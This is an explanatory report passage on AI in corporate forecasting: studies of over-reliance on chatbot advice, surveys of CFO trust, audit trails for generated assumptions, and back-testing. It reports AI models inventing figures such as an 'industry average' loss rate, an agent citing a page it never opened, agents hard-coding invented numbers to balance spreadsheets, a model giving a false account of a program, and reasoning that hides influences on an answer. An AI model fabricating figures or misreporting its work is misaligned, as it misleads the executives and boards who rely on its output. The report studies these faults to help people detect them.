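| | ChatGPT group | Peer group |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in forecast | Up $5.11 | Down $2.20 |
| Accuracy compared with the first forecast | Worse | Better |
| Forecasts that included decimals | More common | Less common |

At a share price of $130, for example, a rise of $5.11 is about 4%. The same percentage increase would lift the subscription company's forecast from $126.0m to about $131m, and if costs stayed the same, forecast operating profit would rise by around 40%.

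The researchers used decimals as a sign of overconfidence. That is reasonable for someone working alone, but ChatGPT often gives figures with decimals, so some participants may have copied its false precision without feeling any more certain.

The experiment lacked a control group that received no advice, so it is hard to say how much ChatGPT itself contributed. Some people may revise their forecasts upward just from thinking about a rising chart for longer. The first forecasts help a little, since they show that the ChatGPT group became less accurate than it had been, not just less accurate than its peers. But the experiment compared a chatbot with a group discussion, and the discussion may have been unusually helpful.

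A single stock over a single month is also a weak test of accuracy, because whether an upward revision helps depends on where the price ends up. If Nvidia's shares had risen well above everyone's forecasts, the same $5.11 upward revision would have made the ChatGPT group more accurate and the cautious peer group less accurate. The finding that the two groups revised their forecasts in opposite directions is therefore more reliable than the finding about which group was more accurate.

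The version of ChatGPT in the study had no live market data, which current assistants usually have. The managers also had no inside knowledge of what they were forecasting. An executive who has tracked customer losses for years may be more likely to reject a wrong forecast of the customer loss rate than a wrong forecast of a share price.

Parra-Moyano and colleagues offer several explanations. ChatGPT may have extended Nvidia's past rise into the future, and people may have trusted its detailed answers over their own judgment. ChatGPT also lacks the fear people can feel when a price has climbed a long way, and people in a group may hold back to avoid looking naive. The experiment did not test these explanations separately. Extrapolation has the best independent support, because GPT-4o also gave too much weight to recent returns in the tests by Chen and colleagues described earlier.

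If ChatGPT's forecasts were too high, the executives could have ended up with worse forecasts without being especially gullible. They had only a price chart and a rough guess of their own, so moving partway toward an answer that seemed better informed could have been sensible, even though the advice turned out to be bad. It would be automation bias only if they had ignored contrary evidence, and the experiment gave them little besides their own first guess.

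### Good advice, bad advice and confidence

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* summarizes three experiments by Shaw and Nave with 1,372 participants in total. Participants took an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. Some could consult an AI assistant whose accuracy the researchers controlled. Accurate advice improved scores, while faulty advice lowered scores below those of people working alone. Consulting the assistant made people more confident whether its advice was accurate or faulty.

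Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting a generated answer with minimal scrutiny. The result on confidence matters most for a board, because if advice raises confidence whether or not the advice is right, directors can learn very little about a forecast from the finance chief's confidence in it.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) describes an experiment closer to the problem of a missing loss rate. Participants could answer each question or choose "I don't know". Those with access to AI advice, most of which was wrong, almost never chose "I don't know". When no money was at stake, they answered more questions than people without AI but got fewer right, and they were roughly two and a half times as confident. Some must have given up answers they knew or could have worked out. Paying people for accuracy partly corrected this, which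 suggests that they could still use their own judgment when they had a reason to.

Both experiments gave participants bad advice by design. If most of the advice had been right, accepting it without much thought would have improved their scores, as it did in Shaw and Nave's accurate condition. The studies show what tends to happen when executives receive bad forecasts, but not how often they receive them.

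People don't always act on advice, even when they like it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity. The researchers assigned 150 people each to discuss the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, with another person or with nobody. Participants preferred the AI advice, but neither kind changed how much they gave. How much to donate depends on a person's values and has no correct answer, so people may be easier to move on a question like next year's revenue, where they believe somebody could know better.

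The evidence from real forecasting work is less direct. *Generative AI for Analysts* (2025) followed stock analysts before and after some of their firms adopted an AI platform from the financial-data company FactSet. Compared with other analysts, those with the platform published their forecasts sooner, but their forecasts became less accurate and investors traded less in response to their reports. The statistical model allowed for differences between analysts and between brokerage firms in each year, but firms chose whether to adopt the platform, and the analysts may have become less accurate because they were hurrying, rather than because they copied the AI's figures.

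### How far people move toward the machine

For numerical forecasts, researchers often measure reliance by the weight of advice, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as how far people shift their answer toward the AI's. The usual formula is:

weight of advice = (final forecast − first forecast) ÷ (advice − first forecast)

If the finance chief first estimates $124.0m, sees the model's forecast of $128.4m and settles on $127.3m, the weight on the model's advice is 3.3 ÷ 4.4 = 0.75. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice and a weight of 1 means adopting it completely. The best weight depends on how accurate the model and the finance chief each are.

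*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) describes an online game with 69 participants. In each round, people forecast a figure for a city government, saw advice from sources such as a company AI system or their own AI assistant, and forecast again. When they saw both AI sources, they gave about a third of the weight to their first forecast and the rest to the AI advice. A finance chief who did the same, starting at $120.0m and seeing two tools that both forecast $129.0m, would end up at about $126.0m.

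Two AI forecasts are not always independent. If a company's planning software and its finance chief's chatbot both assume the loss rate common in text about software companies, their agreement is not further evidence for that rate, but the assumption still influences the company's forecast twice.

Liu and Sinchaisri were mainly interested in what an adviser should do when the listener may also consult a chatbot. Suppose the finance team believes that revenue will be $126.0m and expects the chief executive to average its figure with a chatbot's $128.4m. The team could send $123.6m, so that the average is $126.0m. In their game, a rule of this kind reduced the average error. But if the chief executive doesn't consult the chatbot, the company will plan on a figure that is $2.4m too low. The team would also be putting a number it does not believe into the budget, and people who read the file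 later would not know why.

### When people ignore good advice

People also often reject correct advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment with an AI adviser that was right 75% of the time. Participants overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%.

*From Text to Trust* (2025), another study of AI-assisted decisions, found that participants followed about 61% of the wrong advice (over-reliance) and rejected about 28% of the right advice (under-reliance). They responded correctly in 63.9% of trials, but accepting all the advice would have raised that to 75%. Because the same people made both errors, a company that only warns its staff against trusting AI could easily make the results worse.

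Moone (2026), in *Study: How self-affirmation helps auditors use AI-supported advice*, reports two experiments with experienced auditors in the Netherlands. Before working on an audit case, some wrote about their strongest professional skill and others about their weakest. The case included good advice that relied heavily on an AI system. Those who had written about their weakest skill discounted the advice much more. The researchers think that auditors who feel unskilled with AI protect themselves by dismissing it, so a reviewer's skepticism isn't always a judgment about the evidence.

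Staff who forecast demand for products are a better comparison for a finance team, because they adjust machine forecasts as part of their job. *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* (McKinley, Brau and colleagues, 2026) combined two laboratory experiments with about 575,000 observations from a retailer that was replacing a traditional forecasting model with an AI one. Planners lowered forecasts that were too high, raised those that were too low, and made smaller changes as the system improved. They reacted more strongly to poor forecasts when the forecasts came from AI. Calling a system "AI" had no significant effect by itself in the laboratory, although planners at the retailer made larger adjustments to the AI's forecasts.

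Demand planners can check a forecast against sales figures within days or weeks. An annual budget forecast takes twelve months to check, and by then many other things have changed. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) points out that when feedback is slow, people's attitudes to a system depend on how it feels to use. Its review also finds that people who consider themselves experts tend to rely too little on AI, while novices rely too much. Executives are usually experts on some subjects and novices on others. A subscription company's finance chief may therefore reject a sensible AI estimate of the company's own customer losses but accept an invented industry benchmark.

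Experience also affects how people respond to warnings about uncertain output. *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the "Boring" Stuff* (Murray, 2025) describes research by Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT, who surveyed 277 accountants and analyzed records from 79 small and medium-sized firms. Accountants who used AI finished monthly statements 7.5 days faster and kept more detailed accounts. Senior accountants stepped in when the system flagged low confidence, while junior ones were more likely to accept the flagged output and gained less from the tool. Most of this work was bookkeeping, where mistakes are easier to find than in forecasts.

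People can add considerable value to machine forecasts when they have information the system lacks. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* reports a large field experiment at a chain of spare-parts stores. Profits were 4.92% higher on average when merchants could override the forecast inputs to the system that set stock levels.

### Why the surveys disagree

Three surveys give very different impressions of how far finance executives trust AI. The share who trust it ranges from 5% to 98%, depending on the question:

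| Survey | Respondents | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workiva, May 2026 | 847 top executives in four world regions | Confidence in the accuracy of AI output in annual reports without human review | 84% at least somewhat confident |
| Datarails, July 2026 | 270 finance leaders at large US companies | Trust in AI to produce board-ready reports without human review | 5% |
| PYMNTS, December 2024 | 60 finance chiefs at US companies with revenue of at least $1bn | Trust in generative AI's output for financial reporting | 98% high or complete trust |

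Workiva's *One in Four Executives Say AI Errors Have Reached External Audiences* (2026) reports that 26% of the 847 executives surveyed, or about 220, said internal audits had detected AI errors that reached external audiences or board members. Some press coverage got this backward. Lagonsin (2026), in *Executives trust AI despite errors, Workiva survey finds*, wrote that the audits had caught the mistakes "before they reached" those audiences.

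The 26% counts companies that found at least one mistake, so it is not an error rate. The mistakes could be in any material, not only forecasts. Companies that never audited their use of AI could not have detected any, so the true share may well be higher. The 26% is still stronger evidence than the 84%, because it concerns something that happened rather than how people feel.

"At least somewhat confident" can also describe a finance chief who still insists that someone read the draft. FM magazine's *AI errors and poor data quality fuel investor scrutiny* reports that the figure was 76% rather than 84% among practitioners, who are closer to the work.

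*CFOs spend 26% of time checking AI outputs, survey finds* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that 5% of respondents to a Datarails survey would trust AI to produce a board-ready report with nobody checking it, and 4% would trust it to do the monthly close of the accounts unchecked. Doing so would mean accepting responsibility for whatever the AI produced. Respondents said they spend an average of 26% of the working day checking or correcting AI output. They estimated this from memory, and the figure seems high for senior people, but FSN (2026) also found in its survey of finance staff that extra checking offset much of the time that AI saved.

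Two other findings from the Datarails survey may explain the caution. The most common frustration, which 65% of respondents reported, was a confident answer based on the wrong data. In addition, 56% said that colleagues had received materially different answers to the same prompt with the same data. Someone who has seen a model give different revenue forecasts from the same drivers is unlikely to send either to the board without checking it.

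*Since March, Triple the CFOs Report Very Positive ROI From GenAI* (2025), by the publisher and research firm PYMNTS, reports that at least 91% of the 60 finance chiefs surveyed had high or complete trust in generative AI's output in each of ten areas. A later PYMNTS article gives the best-known result in its title, *97% of CFOs Trust Gen AI to Manage Risk*. But the survey question did not mention removing human review, and the same respondents said that most tasks still needed people. For example, 63% said that producing feedback on employees required human involvement. The respondents were probably thinking of output that their staff would edit before anyone used it.

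With only 60 respondents, one person's answer moves a percentage by 1.7 points. PYMNTS's *What Happens When CFOs Get Serious About Gen AI* (2026), a newer survey of the same size, found that the share citing errors and output problems fell from 80% in July 2025 to 35% in December. Each figure has a margin of error of at least 10 percentage points, so the fall is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain. Respondents could also have become used to the errors. Datarails' 65% came seven months later from a sample more than four times as large.

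Sponsors had some influence over what the surveys asked. Workiva sells software for traceable company reporting, and Datarails sells planning software to finance teams, so both benefit when finance chiefs want AI but worry about unchecked output. CFO Dive reported that in a survey commissioned by Maximor AI, another vendor, 97% of respondents called human oversight critical for accurate data when accounting teams use AI. Most finance chiefs would probably say both that they trust AI, as the other 97% headline reported, and that it needs human oversight.

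### What reduces over-reliance

Researchers and companies have proposed several ways to make people question a machine's forecast. The evidence for most of them is weaker than those recommending them imply, and almost none of it comes from executives working on their own budgets.

Writing down an estimate before seeing the machine's should limit anchoring. In the Nvidia experiment, however, everyone did this and the ChatGPT group still became less accurate. Participants in Liu and Sinchaisri's game also forecast first, yet they gave up about two-thirds of the weight on their own forecasts when they saw two AI recommendations. Neither experiment included people who saw the machine's answer first, so forecasting first may have reduced the problem without preventing it. It also gives the company a record to learn from. If the finance chief records $124.0m before opening the model's $128.4m,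 the company can later check which was closer and learn how much weight to give the model.

Wolczynski and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied less on an AI system's wrong answers when it expressed uncertainty in the first person, as in "I'm not sure". That research involved looking up information, not forecasting. The junior accountants in Choi and Xie's study accepted output even when it was flagged, so a warning seems to help only if readers know how to respond to it. The ranges that models give for their forecasts are usually too narrow, and a narrow range could make people more trusting. A range based on the company's own back-tests, which compare earlier forecasts with what happened, is safer.

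A system can also withhold advice on some decisions. In an experiment by Wolczynski and colleagues, participants made a series of personal finance decisions. Some received AI advice every time, while others received it only on some decisions and knew that the AI advised selectively. The researchers chose at random which decisions came without advice and made sure that all the advice was good, so any difference came from the experience of using the system. People who considered themselves financial experts accepted more of the advice from the selective system, while those who didn't tended to accept less. Selective advice is therefore a remedy for experts who ignore good advice. The experiment provides little evidence about over-reliance, because participants never received bad advice to reject.

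Longer explanations do not seem to help people tell good advice from bad. *From Text to Trust* tested analyses that a language model wrote to accompany AI predictions about people's incomes and about whether offenders would commit another crime. The analyses did not significantly change the accuracy of people's decisions or their over-reliance or under-reliance on the predictions. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, richer displays affected how often people followed the advice but not how well they distinguished correct advice from incorrect. *On humans and AI* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and colleagues, 2026) found that people facing a difficult choice about financial reporting followed a model's advice when it came with an explanation, but tended to discount it otherwise. An explanation may therefore make a forecast more persuasive without helping readers judge it, so a list of the forecast's assumptions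 is more useful to them than a paragraph defending those assumptions.

**Limiting what people can change** has some support in demand forecasting. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) tested a forecasting program whose parts users could see and adjust. Users made the worst changes overall when they could adjust the parts, apparently because the detail overwhelmed people who had no training. In *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain*, Brau, Aloysius and Siemsen (2023) had an algorithm learn how much weight to give human judgment, and its forecasts were more accurate than those people could adjust freely. The spare-parts merchants did well with overrides, but they were changing inputs in a business they knew. At the subscription company, the equivalent would be to let the sales head change the input of 1,500 new customers, with a reason, but not the $126.0m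 forecast.

In the "I don't know" experiment, paying people for accuracy helped them resist wrong advice. A company could try something similar by scoring its forecasters on the accuracy of their forecasts. But managers who earn bonuses for beating a budget forecast have a reason to make it low, so the company would have to reward accuracy separately from performance.

Naming a challenger means giving someone the job of arguing against the forecast before the board sees it. The closest test is the Nvidia experiment, in which the peer groups' forecasts improved. But those groups talked to each other instead of consulting ChatGPT, so the experiment did not show that discussion corrects a forecast that ChatGPT has already influenced. Parra-Moyano and colleagues recommend combining ChatGPT with peer discussion, which is sensible, but their study did not test it. Executives may also misuse a challenger's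 advice. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), a study of second opinions in AI-assisted decisions, notes that people also discount good advice from other people and overuse bad advice.

The challenger's method probably matters more than the title. A colleague who reads the model's explanation and then asks whether $128.4m "feels right" is anchored to the same number as everyone else. A colleague who uses the billing records to calculate the forecast independently would get $126.0m, and could then trace the $2.4m difference to the loss rate. This takes a few minutes when a forecast has five inputs. When an agent has built the forecast from hundreds of inputs, the challenger needs to be able to see where each one came from.

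## Tracing and testing a generated assumption

Suppose a reviewer opens the subscription company's three-year plan and finds a loss rate of 6%. The cell contains 0.06 and nothing else. To learn how the number got there, the reviewer needs an audit trail, the stored record from which another person can reconstruct how a figure came about and who approved it. For a generated assumption, a full record has eight items:

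| Item | Question | What the reviewer finds for the 6% |
|---|---|---|
| Source document and cell | Does the number exist outside the model? | No source for 6%; the billing report has 10% |
| Prompt | What did the analyst ask for and supply? | Customers, price and new sales, but no loss rate |
| Retrieved text | What else did the model have to work from? | Nothing about customer losses |
| Model version and settings | Which system produced the number? | The dated version, and whether web search was on |
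| Code or formulas | How did 6% become $130.8m? | (10,000 × 0.94 + 1,500) × $12,000 |
| Output | What exactly did the model write? | "The industry average of 6%" |
| Human edits | Did anyone change the number afterwards? | No |
| Approver | Who accepted it, and what did they see? | The finance chief, who saw only $130.8m |

With all eight, the reviewer can find the source of the 6% loss rate in a few minutes. Neither the prompt nor the retrieved text contains a loss rate, so the model made up the figure. Without a saved copy of the retrieved text, the reviewer couldn't rule out that the model had misread a real figure in a document it found.

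Tracing an assumption requires the retrieved text as well as the citation. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a report in which an AI agent listed six ratings of Volkswagen's environmental and social record and cited a page on the company's website as the primary source. The agent's log showed that it never opened that page and that all 25 of its attempts to open two similar addresses failed. The ratings may be right, but nobody can tell where the agent got them.

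### When the number is real but belongs to something else

*Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of papers written by AI research agents, distinguishes invented numbers from real numbers that an agent reports for the wrong thing. A reviewer who searches the stored inputs can catch only the invented ones.

When agents work from documents, the more common fault is now a number that matches its source but refers to something other than what the agent stated. *NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) tested three agents on 540 questions from US company filings. It checked whether each number in their answers matched the cited source and, separately, whether the number referred to the company, measure, period, unit and scope that the agent had stated. Between 95% and 99% of the numbers matched their source. Among the numbers that failed any check, the share that matched the source but referred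 to something else was 82% for Claude Opus 5.5, 77% for GPT-6 Astra and 68% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

For example, GPT-6 Astra reported that the investment group Point72 held 256 shares of a video game company. That number was in the filing, but it was for one firm in the group. The whole group held 2,854,645 shares. On questions about group totals, fewer than half of the numbers each agent gave were for the quantity asked about. A budget would contain an equivalent error if it reported one region's loss rate as the whole company's.

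The percentages depend partly on the scoring, which also counts correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs. Without those cases, the percentages fall to between 54% and 72%. The agents also had to use a fixed search tool that often missed relevant pages.

Besides a link, the source entry for a loss rate should therefore state whose rate it is, whether it counts customers or revenue, which year it covers, whether it is annual or monthly, and which customers it includes.

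### What breaks the trail

A reviewer who lacks the stored output may try to recreate it by running the prompt again, but this often fails, even at a temperature of zero, which should make a model always choose the most probable next word. In *LLM Output Drift*, Khatchadourian and Franco (2025) ran financial tasks on five models, with 16 runs for each combination of task and settings. At temperature zero, two small models gave identical answers in every run, while the much larger GPT-OSS-120B gave matching answers in only 12.5% of runs. They cite a test by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, in which 1,000 identical requests to another large model produced 80 different answers. The lab traced the variation mainly to servers processing requests in batches whose size changes with demand.

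Khatchadourian and Franco conclude that the largest model is unsuitable for regulated work. That seems too strong, because their measure counts any change in wording as a failure. The company also doesn't need to reproduce an answer it has saved. If a rerun gives 8% instead of 6%, the reviewer learns that the number is unstable but not where the 6% came from.

Agents add further variation, because each run can use different tools or use them in a different order. In *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4 handled 50 invented data problems three times each. It reached the same decision in all three runs for 84% of the cases, but used the same tools in the same order for only 26%. When a trade had a negative price, all three runs decided to quarantine the record, but only one also called the tool that refers a problem to a person. Storing only the decisions would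 have hidden that difference.

Khatchadourian also distinguishes a live rerun, in which the agent queries today's systems, from a replay with stored copies of the original data. Only the stored copies can show whether the billing system returned 10% on the day someone built the plan. The study lost some of its own stored data. In cases where the decision changed between runs, the software rewrote the log and left the tools' results blank, so nobody could check whether the evidence supported the decisions.

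Vendors can also change the model. Graham and colleagues requested one of their models as "gpt-5.4", and they note that this name is an alias and that OpenAI can change the version behind it without notice. Their second model, Gemma 4, stays the same because they ran it from their own copy of its files. *Advanced Applications of Generative AI in Actuarial Science* (2025) recommends requesting a specific dated version, rerunning a fixed set of tests after any change, and recording the version and settings with every output. A company can request a dated version only as long as the vendor keeps it running.

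Pasting is the most common way to lose a source. An analyst copies 6% from a chat window into a spreadsheet, then copies $130.8m from the spreadsheet onto a slide, and neither pasted figure links back to where it came from. Agents also break these links inside a workbook. The two agents in *FrontierFinance* often replaced formulas with fixed values, and sometimes made a balance sheet balance by inserting an implausible invented number. Poeltl and colleagues found that work by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models was harder for a reviewer to trace when the models ran in Excel add-ins than when they ran in the vendors' own apps. The add-ins often left out explanations of formulas and the sources of assumptions.

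If an analyst uses a personal chatbot account, the company may have no record of it. KPMG's *AI Assurance, Risk, and Governance*, a July 2026 paper for executives who run corporate accounting, reports that nearly all chief accounting officers are concerned about unapproved AI use. Most of them see it as an attempt to save time rather than as misconduct, and try to make the approved tools more convenient instead of only blocking the others. Most finance organizations can manage the AI they know about but have no reliable way to find the rest. Some have started central catalogs of their AI tools, but often find it easier to build the catalog than to staff the team that reviews it.

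According to KPMG, external auditors now ask whether AI is involved in financial reporting, and some have added the question to the statements that executives sign every quarter. An executive who signs without a full catalog is partly guessing. KPMG audits companies and advises them on AI, so it benefits when companies worry about this. Its paper describes what clients are discussing and does not measure how common each practice is. The paper gives no sample size for its one poll, in which 90% of respondents reported strong pressure from the top to adopt AI.

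KPMG also reports that companies largely avoid using AI to prepare financial statements or record transactions, because they can't yet show auditors how it works. Many now apply strict controls to AI used for financial recording and lighter ones to everyday productivity tools. A budget forecast could easily fall under the lighter controls, even though the subscription company's borrowing depends on it.

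### What a model's own explanation is worth

When the record has gaps, the obvious step is to ask the model where it got the 6%. It usually gives a sensible answer, and several recent studies have tested how trustworthy such answers are.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 freely downloadable models on 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with a hint pointing to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases the model switched to the hinted answer, and its written reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used the same method and found lower rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

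The rates depend a lot on how researchers measure them. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8% in Young's test, where the hints were more explicit, and judging the same 10,276 cases differently raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. The differences between kinds of hint are more useful to a finance team. Models acknowledged the hint 53.9% of the time when it was an expert's opinion, but only 35.5% of the time when it was an answer they had supposedly given before. A chief executive's hoped-for revenue and last quarter's forecast could influence a budget in much the same way as these hints.

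Acknowledgments also tended to appear only in the reasoning, which most users never read. In a rougher count based on keywords, they appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts and 28.6% of the final answers. Companies should therefore save the reasoning if they can.

The best evidence in favor of explanations comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They gave 18 models yes/no questions, such as whether an employee with a certain profile was likely to leave, and collected each model's answer and explanation. Other models then predicted how the first would answer for a slightly different profile, with and without its explanation. The researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

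gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the gain is 0.06 ÷ 0.20 = 30%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%, and a model's own explanations helped more than those written by stronger models. However, 5–15% of explanations were so misleading that every predictor got the answer wrong.

A test on financial data was less encouraging. In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) had four small models predict bankruptcies, loan repayments and the expiry of professional licenses. They asked the models whether each input, such as a financial ratio, would raise, lower or not affect the prediction, then measured its effect by varying the inputs. Even when the models also gave reasons, their answers matched the measured effect only 29–57% of the time, against 33% for guessing. These models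 are old and have at most 9 billion parameters, so current ones may do better.

A model can settle on an answer before it writes any reasoning. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that on some tasks a simple program can read the final answer from the model's internal activations before the explanation begins. Similarly, *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) notes that a model can recall a figure from training and then cite a document that happens to confirm it. Training models to give verifiably correct answers does not seem to help. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) compared three agents trained this way with versions without that training on four sets of questions. Only one of the 12 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and in that one the trained agent did slightly worse.

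Whether a model actually used the source it cites matters much more for an assumption about next year than for a historical figure. If the billing report shows a 10% loss rate for this year, it is good evidence for that figure even if the model never used it. But several sources could support different numbers for next year. If the model settles on 6% and then finds a survey to support it, the citation hides the choice to ignore the company's own 10%.

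Models sometimes admit to inventing things, but these admissions need checking too. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) describes a case in which Claude Fable 5 gave a false account of what a program did, in the same confident tone as its accurate figures. When challenged, it called the false claims "statements I invented to sound complete". The researcher could believe this admission because the source files supported it.

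A model's explanation is therefore useful mainly as a lead; as *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) puts it, "plausibility is not source tracking." The reviewer can open any document the explanation cites, and can replace a 6% rate described as an assumption with the company's own rate. If the explanation is that large corporate customers rarely leave, the reviewer can change the customer description to small businesses and see whether the rate moves. The forecast may still depend on assumptions that the explanation doesn't mention.

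### Designs that keep the sources

A company can avoid much of this tracing by limiting what the model can do. In the simplest design, the model proposes drivers and a fixed spreadsheet does the calculations. The instructions for agents in *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* are a good template because they require every forecast cell to be a live formula that refers to an assumptions sheet, and they forbid pasting numbers calculated elsewhere.

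In the subscription company's workbook, the assumptions sheet could have a row for the loss rate, with columns for the proposed value, its source, the accepted value and the person who accepted it. The model would write only in the first two columns. Its 6% would then appear next to an empty source cell. An analyst who entered 10% as the accepted value would change the whole plan at once.

KPMG reports that early adopters are turning to tools that write code because a program gives the same result every time. However, the model may write a different program each time. In the actuarial paper, a model translated the same code ten times, and the versions differed in wording, although all passed the tests. The company should therefore approve one version and reuse it instead of asking for a new one every month.

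A stricter design requires the model to link each number to a record. Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, a proposal from the World Bank, works like this:

1. A program retrieves records from a database. Each has an identifier, a measure, an entity, a date, a value and a unit.
2. The model writes its answer and attaches a record's identifier to each number.
3. Separate software compares the number with the record under a stated rule, such as an exact match or a match after rounding.
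4. The screen marks matching numbers as verified. It shows a number without a link unmarked, and can flag one that fails the check.

If the model linked its 6% to the company's record of 10%, the check would fail. If it provided no link, the 6% would appear without a mark. The model can't fake a mark by typing one, because the display software adds the marks.

Solatorio states that the check covers only numbers the model links, so a figure goes unmarked if the model omits its link, and that a match with a record does not show the record is true. No database holds next year's loss rate, so the best available record for a forecast is the row on the assumptions sheet. A verified mark would then mean only that the model copied an approved assumption correctly.

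The mark would also miss some numbers that refer to the wrong thing. A model could link 12% to the correct record for last year but describe it as this year's rate. Software could check the description as well, but Zhu and colleagues needed 216 written rules to define the right answers for three kinds of filing, and their checker made mistakes. Correcting the checker raised the share of Claude's numbers that passed the check on meaning from 70.8% to 93.8%, although Claude's answers had not changed.

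| Design | Main costs | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model proposes drivers, spreadsheet calculates | Building and updating the template; less freedom to model something new | A driver with a poor source; a mistake in the template |
| Every number links to a record | Turning company data into clean records; many unmarked numbers at first | A wrong record; a right number with a wrong description |
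| Agent works freely with a full log | Storing confidential data; reading long logs | Nobody reads the log; the log is incomplete |

For a forecast with a few drivers, the fixed spreadsheet probably gives the most benefit for the effort. It makes the company keep the most important part of the trail, the list of assumptions, and finance staff already know how to review one. Full logs make more sense for agents that query company systems, but they take time to read, and finance chiefs already spend a lot of time checking AI output.

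### Back-testing the 6%

An audit trail shows where a number came from, but the company needs a back-test to find out whether the model's numbers are any good. Comparing forecast and actual revenue works surprisingly badly as a back-test, although it is the natural choice.

The invented loss rate inflates the first-year forecast by $4.8m. This bias is smaller than the standard deviation of a sound forecast's error, which is about $5.7m if the drivers vary independently. Revenue would still exceed the inflated forecast in about one year in five, making the model look cautious.

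A standard 5% test raises an alarm when the miss is larger than 1.96 standard deviations, or $11.2m. With a bias of $4.8m, that happens in only about 13% of years. Averaging over several years helps, because the standard deviation of an average of *n* independent errors is 5.7 ÷ √*n*. To have an 80% chance of detecting the bias, the company needs:

*n* = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 5.7 ÷ 4.8)² ≈ 11.1

The 1.96 comes from the 5% test and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The result rounds up to 12 annual forecasts. A company that looks only for forecasts that are too high needs nine. If bad years tend to follow one another, it needs more. No company will have 12 annual forecasts from the same language model, because vendors replace their models long before 12 years pass.

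Testing the loss rate directly is much faster. The model assumed 6%, but the actual rate averages 10% with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, so the 4-point bias is twice the standard deviation. The same formula gives (2.80 × 2 ÷ 4)² ≈ 2, or two years instead of 12. Revenue takes longer to test because it also depends on price and new customers, and variation in those hides the error in the loss rate.

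The company can detect the problem even sooner with monthly figures. Suppose renewals are spread evenly over the year instead of all falling on January 1, so about 833 contracts come up each month. At a 6% loss rate the company expects to lose 50 of them, and at 10% it loses 83. If customers decide independently, the standard deviation is about 7, so the extra 33 losses are almost five standard deviations. One month is enough to show that 6% is wrong for this year, which leaves eleven months to cut spending or revise the forecast.

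It takes longer to show that the model's assumptions are regularly too low. Twelve months in the same year are not twelve independent tests, because one competitor's price cut can affect them all. If the monthly errors have a correlation of ρ, then *n* months are worth about:

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5, twelve months provide less evidence than two independent months. Five segments, such as regions or customer types, with the same correlation also provide less evidence than two independent ones, although they show where the error is. Segments can also be too small. Among 100 customers, six losses would be expected at a 6% rate, and ten in a month or a year could easily be chance.

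The company can get more tests by hiding past results from the current model, as described earlier. It has to repeat these tests when the vendor changes the model, so it should keep the prompts and data ready to reuse.

The quickest check is to compare the assumption with results the company already has. Its last two loss rates were 12% and 10%, so a forecast of 6% would be four points below the lowest on record. A spreadsheet rule could require a written reason and a named source for any driver more than two points from the latest actual figure. The rule would also stop some correct forecasts of real improvements, though somebody should be able to supply the reason for those.

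All of these tests depend on saving the drivers as they stood when the board approved the plan. If an analyst replaces the 6% with 10% in March and saves over the old file, the December back-test will make the forecast of customer losses look accurate.

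## What internal control and audit standards ask for

Auditors don't normally examine a company's internal budget, which is for management and the board. They report on the annual financial statements, which mostly describe what has already happened. The subscription company's main protection against an invented loss rate is therefore its own internal control, the procedures it uses to keep its operations, reporting and legal compliance reliable. But several figures in the audited statements depend on forecasts, and finance teams often take these from the budget, in which case the auditor needs to know where the loss rate came from.

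### How a forecast enters the accounts

A forecast can affect the audited figures in four main ways:

- Goodwill impairment: when a company pays more for a business than its separate assets are worth, it records the difference as goodwill. It has to reduce ("impair") the goodwill if the business can no longer support that value, and the test usually rests on forecast cash flows.
- Going concern: management has to judge whether the company can keep operating, usually for at least the next year. If the subscription company owes $30m, it is within its lender's cap at a 10% loss rate, which allows $36.0m, and in breach at 12%, which allows $28.8m.
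- Deferred tax: past losses can reduce future tax bills, but a company can record that saving as an asset only if it expects enough taxable profit to use it.
- Expected credit losses: a company estimates how much its customers or borrowers will fail to pay, partly from forecasts of the economy.

Goodwill impairment tests have the closest link to the budget. Under IAS 36, the international accounting standard on impairment, a company that calculates a business's value in use starts from the latest budgets that management has approved. These normally cover no more than five years, and the company extends them with a steady or declining growth rate.

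Suppose the subscription company once bought a smaller rival and now tests the combined business as a single unit. The carrying amount, which is the value of the unit in the accounts, is $150m. The company expects a cash flow of $10m next year and discounts future cash at 9% a year, because money received later is worth less and may not arrive. To keep the sums simple, the cash flow then grows at the same rate forever:

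value = next year's cash flow ÷ (discount rate − growth rate)

| Growth rate | Value | Impairment |
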